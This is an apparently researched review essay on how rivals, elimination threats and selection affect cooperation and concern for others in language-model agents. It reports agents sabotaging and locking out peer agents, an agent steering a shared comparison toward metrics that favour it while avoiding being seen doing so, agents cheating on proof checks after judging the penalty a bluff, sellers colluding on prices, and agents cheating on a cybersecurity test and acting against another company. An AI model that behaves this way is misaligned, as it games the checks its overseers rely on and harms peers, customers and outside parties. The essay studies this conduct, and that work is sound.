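In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the rules of a game could keep selfish agents cooperative. They instructed six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. One was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. The others were a three-player public goods game, a game about trusting a partner with an investment, and a game about undercutting a rival's price. In a single round with no added rules, recent models almost always defected. The exception was the oldest model, GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

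The researchers then added one of four mechanisms.

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but can see the new partner's recent history.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players have delegated and defects if only one has. A player that refuses then gets at most 1 against a partner that delegates, while two players that delegate get 2 each.
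- **Contracts:** players can agree to payments that depend on what they do. If anyone who defects has to pay the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, so cooperating is better.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. Tewolde and colleagues then imitated users who switch to whichever model earns more by running 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting with equal shares of the six models. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

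| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.32 | Not tested |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 0.23 | Not tested |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection drove out the more cooperative models, including GPT-4o, when there was no mechanism to support cooperation. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the same kind of selection instead reduced the share of models that failed to cooperate when cooperating benefited them.

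Concern for others doesn't explain the cooperation. The same models defected when there was no mechanism, and when they explained why they cooperated, they mostly cited their own payoffs and almost never a dislike of unequal outcomes. This may be because they were told to maximise their own points, so the experiment doesn't show that they lack concern for others when they are free to act on it. It does show that an agent's concern for others need not matter if the rules are good enough. For example, a callous trading agent has no reason to ruin its partner if it has signed a contract with a large enough penalty for doing so.

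Reputation was much less effective, which matters because agents in open markets often meet strangers. Models defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so a good record did not help an agent. Showing the records of earlier partners lowered cooperation further, whereas Claude's populations in the donor game did better with that information. Tewolde and colleagues have no evolutionary result for reputation, because an agent's payoff under reputation depends on the whole mixture of partners and not on one opponent at a time. It is therefore unknown whether selection would increase cooperation under reputation as it did under repetition.

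### Whether models recognise the games

Many textbooks and articles discuss the prisoner's dilemma and recommend tit-for-tat. A model that recognises the game may be repeating that advice instead of showing how it would treat a trading partner.

Several results fit this suspicion. Tewolde and colleagues' models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, possibly because their training data contained so much about it, though it is also the simplest of the four games. Cooperative agents could withstand competition in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the Coin Game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that the Coin Game has no equally famous strategy for models to copy, but it also requires planning on a grid, and cooperative play may be harder to program there.

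The disguised prompts are the most direct evidence. Hiding the prisoner's dilemma in a realistic story raised the share of aggressive wins for all four models Zúñiga Bolívar tested. The effect was larger when eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start and made no mistakes, with aggression winning 12–36% of the time under the direct prompt and 32–65% under the disguised one. But the story changes more than the game's name. A trade negotiation may cue hard bargaining, and part of a model's strategy may be lost when it is translated back into moves.

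Recognizing a game does not always make models look kinder. Textbooks recommend defecting in a single round and reciprocating in repeated ones, and recent models did roughly this in *CoopEval*. A textbook idea of aggression may have weakened the aggressive programs in the Moran experiments. With the direct prompt, most of GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive programs always defected. With the disguised prompt, its aggressive programs earned 2.40 points a round against cooperative ones, more than twice as much as with the direct prompt. If models fall back on well-known but weak strategies when asked to be aggressive, these experiments will underestimate how well exploiters could do.

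In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models to predict from a program's code whether it would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. It must have been following the programs' logic to some extent, not just relying on names, although a model could still recognise a famous strategy by its structure.

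### Toy dilemmas and agent properties

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that experiments of this kind cannot provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave. Besides the problem of famous games, it gives four reasons. Simple dilemmas leave out most of what matters in real interactions. Small changes in wording can alter a model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same. Models may behave differently when they notice they are being tested. Current agents are not very good at pursuing goals, so they may cooperate only because they fail to see how to exploit their partner.

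The last objection applies well to the Moran experiments, where aggressive programs lost partly because they were badly designed, but less well to *CoopEval*. The models there identified defection as the better choice in a single round, and most changed their behaviour when the rules changed. The foundation's evidence for poor strategy dates from 2024, and the models have improved since. The objection about wording is still strong, since changing the prompt or translator changed several of the results above.

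The foundation proposes studying specific properties of agents instead. Researchers would use many different tasks to measure how strongly an agent has a property, and would separately study how that property affects interactions between agents. The suggested properties include theory of mind, altruism (helping others at a material loss to oneself), and preferences that place a negative value on others' success, such as spite. The foundation would reserve simulated dilemmas for testing predictions, such as the prediction that a group of agents with certain properties will cooperate.

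This approach suits the question about psychopathy better than another count of cooperative moves. An agent that reciprocates without caring about anyone and a considerate agent that refuses to be exploited can make the same moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but a test of altruism would distinguish them. The list would also need to include whether an agent that can model others does so only when it benefits. The foundation's distinction between what an agent can do and what it tends to do allows for this addition.

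Measuring a property such as altruism also requires a scenario, and models may recognise that scenario or react to its wording. The foundation accepts that badly defined properties could make results useless. It also warns that current models' inclinations come mainly from training to be helpful and harmless, so they may reveal little about agents trained for other purposes.

None of the selection experiments measured altruism separately from success in the game. Pilgrim and colleagues' market could be adapted to do this by asking each agent, before the first round and after the last, whether it would give up a small sum to spare a stranger a larger loss. The choice would not affect the agent's survival. If willingness fell more in the competitive markets than in the neutral condition, selection would have reduced the agents' concern for others. If it fell equally in all conditions, the cause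 would be the way the model rewrites instructions.

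## How language-model agents behave when told they have rivals

Rivals can also change an agent's behaviour without retraining or selection among its copies. This situational pressure often comes from a few sentences in the agent's instructions, so researchers can run the same model with and without them. The results are harder to interpret, because a model told that the loser will be removed may give less weight to its opponents' welfare, or it may write what a desperate contestant in a story would write.

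### The threat of elimination

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) debate over several rounds. In the competitive version, they also told each agent that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the platform would remove the loser, but still instructed it to put the task first.

A language model scored every answer from 0 to 4 for boasting, inflammatory tone, aggressiveness and flattery. The table shows the average of the four scores. The last column gives the scores when another model commented on the quality of the answers after each round.

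| | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding a fact** | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| **Research proposal** | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| **Persuasive essay** | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The essays' score for factual accuracy also fell, from 0.50 to 0.26 out of 1. The threat clearly made the models' writing worse, but this is weak evidence of callousness. The scoring counted an answer as aggressive if it presented an opponent's idea as incomplete or inferior, which a debater can do without contempt. The fair judge's effect suggests that the agents boasted because they expected it to help them win, although the judge's comments may just have drawn their attention back to the task.

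In another version, agents voted each round on whose answer was worst, and the losers left the group. Agents increasingly voted against an opponent to protect themselves, which Ma and colleagues call scapegoating. In the essay debates, the scapegoating score rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third. But if one agent leaves each round, only two remain by the third round, and each has only one peer to blame, so an honest vote could look strategic.

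The models' own accounts afterwards are even less reliable. When the researchers told each of the four models that it had lost, it accepted its punishment at least 98% of the time. In a later test with ten models and a more detailed questionnaire, the same four accepted punishment no more than 8% of the time and usually accused someone else. Their answers probably depend more on the questions than on any stable attitude to rivals.

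The debates also can't show which part of the instructions mattered, because the zero-sum rule, the single winner and the threat of removal were all given together. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested similar elements separately. In its simulation, an agent reads about a real event that went viral, then chooses a meme and an online community to post it in. The agent earns "karma", a score based on upvotes. Some memes are harmful, such as those that mock a disability or present invented claims about a public figure as fact. The instructions warn that offensive memes have a 30% chance of being removed, which lowers the agent's karma.

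In the relaxed condition, an agent starts with 15,000 karma and aims for 25,000. In the hardship condition, the agent is told that it has been losing, must reach 50,000, and will be eliminated if it falls to 10,000. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under hardship, on average 58% of the time, up from 43%.

The researchers then varied the instructions for three of the models. A higher target, threatening language and an order to pursue karma aggressively each made no clear difference alone. Adding an elimination rule in calm language raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, and making the wording aggressive as well added only 2 percentage points. The effect of the rule is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 to 17 points, but dramatic language does not explain it well.

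Role-play is harder to rule out, because the elimination rule may suggest a story in which people abandon their scruples to survive. One could test this by choosing at random who is eliminated, so that karma doesn't affect survival. If harmful choices still rose, the model would be responding to the theme of survival, since posting offensive memes would no longer help it survive.

### Harm that does not pay

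The harmful memes were a bad way to survive anyway. In the right community, a harmless meme with a base value of *b* earns 6*b*. A harmful one earns 6*b* if it stays up but loses 4*b* if moderators remove it, so on average it earns

0.7 × 6*b* − 0.3 × 4*b* = 3*b*.

Harmful memes had a slightly higher base value than the best harmless ones, averaging 850 against 757, but after removals they earned only 2,550 karma on average, against 4,542. The agents knew about the removals but not these figures, and they seem to have assumed that offensive content would earn enough karma to make up for being removed.

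Blair and colleagues found that psychopathic participants learned poorly from punishment, which resembles persisting with choices that bring losses. Sakib and colleagues report that agents competing in a tournament chose harmful memes 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% after a round without one. They conclude that removal did not deter the agents, but these percentages pool agents with very different habits.

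Suppose that one agent chooses harmful memes in 90% of rounds and another in 20%, and neither ever reacts to a removal. If each harmful meme has a 30% chance of being removed, the first agent will have about 27 removals in 100 rounds and the second about six, so most rounds that follow a removal are the first agent's. Across both agents, the share of harmful choices is 77% after a removal and 51% after a round without one, even though removals had no effect on either agent's choices.

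A better test is to change the punishment. When the researchers raised the stated chance of removal to 50%, the agents did not make fewer harmful choices. This is consistent with a failure to weigh penalties, but it does not show a failure to learn from them, because the agents could have acted on the stated risk without first being punished.

### Rivals without hardship

In Sakib and colleagues' tournament, all ten models competed in the same market with a live leaderboard. If two of them posted in the same community, both earned 30% less. The table shows results for five of the models, and the average for all ten, under each of the three conditions. The last three columns show how often agents that chose a harmful meme mentioned a problem when describing the memes.

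| | Harmful: relaxed | Harmful: hardship | Harmful: tournament | Mentioned: relaxed | Mentioned: hardship | Mentioned: tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 39% | 61% | 22% | 100% | 43% | 74% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 26% | 45% | 29% | 100% | 46% | 86% |
| **Mistral Large** | 38% | 55% | 50% | 55% | 31% | 18% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 31% | 58% | 22% | 100% | 90% | 29% |
| **Gemma3-27B** | 72% | 85% | 92% | 29% | 39% | 95% |
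| **All ten models** | 43% | 58% | 46% | 73% | 47% | 52% |

Rivals had much less effect on harmful choices than hardship did. Six models chose harmful memes more often in the tournament than in the relaxed condition, and four chose them less often. The comparison is rough, because the tournament also changed the market's rules and asked agents to write about their competitors' strategies. Still, it gives little support to the idea that seeing rivals on a leaderboard generally makes models less considerate.

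The three models that chose the fewest harmful memes finished in the top three. An owner who kept only the winners in this market would therefore have kept the most restrained models, largely because the designers had made harmful memes a poor investment.

### Agents that stop mentioning the harm

If an agent says a meme would harm others and posts it anyway, it gives that harm too little weight, which points to a lack of concern. An agent that posts the meme without comment might not have considered the harm. Under relaxed conditions, GPT-5.1 named a problem every time it chose a harmful meme. Under hardship, it usually named none.

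When their only task was to recognise harm, with no market or karma, the models called 81 of 92 of the memes harmful. In the market under pressure, they mentioned a problem with only 49 of those 92. This resembles a lack of automatic perspective-taking.

However, the measure is crude. It searches the agent's description for about 30 words, which include "risk", "ban" and "removal" as well as "harmful" and "offensive". An agent that writes "this one is risky" may be worried about its own karma rather than the people the meme mocks. The search also counts matches inside longer words, so "urban" counts as "ban". Hardship also made agents more likely to mark a separate field for acknowledging risk, so some may have moved the warning there instead of dropping it.

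Another experiment suggests that inattention wasn't the main cause of the harmful choices. Three models faced the same events and pressure, but advised a client instead of investing for themselves. They mentioned problems more often, by 12.6 percentage points on average. If they had been choosing harmful memes because they overlooked the harm, these choices should have become rarer. They became 9.1 points more common, though with only 33 events per model, the rise may be partly chance. On this evidence, getting a model to mention a problem is not enough to make the model act on it.

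### Fighting for food and competing for mates

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put agents in a more literal struggle for survival. Sixteen agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved around a grid where they could gather food, trade and attack each other. Each turn used up some of an agent's food, and agents that ran out died. When a turn used 2 units, two runs had 76 and 85 attacks, and only three or four agents survived all 60 turns.

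A later version kept the same food requirement but let agents reproduce. Eight agents could propose reproducing to the other eight, which could accept or refuse. The agents made no attacks in 40 turns, and 12 were alive at the end.

No agent attacked another, and a motive that applies only to potential mates does not easily explain this. An agent that needs others to choose it has a reason to treat them well for as long as it needs them, since a potential mate is worth more to it alive. But if that were its only reason to be considerate, it would still have had a motive to attack rival suitors, unless it expected the choosers to hold this against it.

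The comparison also uses only one run of the new version, which had a smaller grid, fewer turns and extra actions such as sending messages. In five runs of earlier versions with the same food cost and number of food sources, the number of attacks ranged from 10 to 85. Small changes to the simulation could therefore explain much of the difference.

More hardship did not make these agents clearly more aggressive either. When Pasichnyk raised the amount of food agents used each turn from 2 to 7 units, attacks fell to 19, mainly because agents died sooner, but stayed between about 10% and 15% of all actions. Trades rose from 11 or 12 to 29 at 5 units, then fell again at higher levels. Each result above 2 units comes from one run, but the peak suggests that scarcity can give agents a reason to trade as well as to fight.

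The prompt's wording may explain the violence as well as scarcity does. The prompt told each agent that it was in a "survival arena" and listed attacking among its possible actions. It gave no advice on strategy, but a model trained on text about gladiators and survival games can infer a strategy from that wording. A simple test would be to call the same grid a "shared farm".

### Conflict without a threat

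Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict between three copies of a Claude model that each had to convert the same software into a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model it tested, for up to four hours at a time.

Agents from every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals', becoming more aggressive over time. Incompatible instructions were enough to produce this behavior. Anthropic reports no threat of removal and no prize for winning, so a motive to survive does not explain it well.

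The agents' first mistake was to take conflicting instructions for hostility. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a recurring inability to consider the other agents' goals. The escalation was also self-defeating, because neither side could finish its work while the fight continued. Someone who considers others only out of self-interest would have done so here, so the failure looks more like poor use of theory of mind than callous calculation.

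Outcomes varied by model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent shut the others out or never reached a settlement. In other cases, agents gave up and refused to escalate. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

A simple test for the trading agent was to tell it about the harm and see whether it offered better terms. Agents here faced a similar test when they learned that the others were following instructions of their own, and many stopped fighting. This is evidence against a complete lack of concern, but it isn't decisive, because an endless conflict was bad for everyone. Stronger evidence comes from some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, in which one agent had already won by force, but the lockout was later reversed and the agents agreed to a truce.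 A purely selfish winner had little reason to allow this, though a model trained to defer to people might do so without caring about its rivals.

An agent could also use its understanding of its rivals to win a contest they had agreed to. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter by comparing how well their versions performed. One of them looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and gave up their assigned task.

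The Mythos models often shut their rivals out before resolving the conflict, so they were not consistently gentler. Their greater capability let them use force sooner. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and every contest was between copies of the same model, so the results may not show how a Claude agent would treat an unfamiliar rival.

### When cheating peers win

Rivals can also put pressure on an agent by getting away with misconduct. In the newsletter *Import AI 472*, Clark summarises a case that Google DeepMind published in 2026. The company set 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work on 71 mathematical problems. Their instructions forbade cheating and said that the organisers would detect it and give no credit.

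After the agents had solved 37 problems honestly, one found a way to get false proofs accepted. The method spread, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34.

| | Agents |
|---|---|
| **Cheated without hesitating** | 9 |
| **Hesitated, then cheated** | 5 |
| **Refused and protested** | 24 |
| **Never learned of the cheating** | 62 |

The five agents that changed their minds are the closest thing to evidence in this case that competition corrupts. A problem was removed from the shared pool once any agent solved it, so honest agents' unfinished work became worthless while cheats moved up the leaderboard. Some of the five also concluded that the threatened penalty was a bluff. That second reason has little to do with rivalry, because an agent working alone could have learned this by trying the trick itself.

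Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, nearly two thirds objected by reporting it, warning others publicly, or stopping work until the organisers restored fair conditions. Every agent started from the same model and the same rules, so the differences between them must have come from chance and from what each encountered. The behaviour of a single agent, whether one of the five converts or one of the protesters, therefore doesn't show that the model itself is callous or principled.

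The case is weaker evidence about concern for others than about rule-breaking. Agents that cheated harmed honest peers by taking credit for problems those peers were still working on. But an honest agent could protest without sympathy for its peers, because it had its own reasons to want the problems reopened. One protester suspected that the exercise was a test of its conduct. The instructions demanded genuine proofs, which might explain the protests but cannot explain why other agents cheated. To isolate the effect of rivals, DeepMind would need to give each agent its own set of problems and the same opportunity to cheat, and see whether fewer cheated.

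### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Competing agents sometimes cooperate instead of fighting. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods that they had all bought at the same wholesale price. Each was supposed to maximise its own profit. The agents began to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel, and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They matched each other's publicly listed prices to the penny when they had no such channel.

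The colluding sellers gave up the gains from undercutting each other because each expected to earn more at the customers' expense, not out of generosity. A test that measured only how the sellers treated one another would have rated them as highly cooperative.

Cooperation can also break down without one agent exploiting another. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, so none of them gained from defecting.

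Cooperation can also help agents harm an outsider. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents that were cheating on a cybersecurity test worked together against another company, Hugging Face. Their cooperation did not imply any concern for that company. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the incident as a landmark for AI safety.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group of agents doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members. An agent that would refuse to do a harmful task alone might do a harmless-looking part of it in a group. To find out how a group treats outsiders, researchers would have to test the whole group and include an outsider whom its members could avoid harming only by giving something up themselves.
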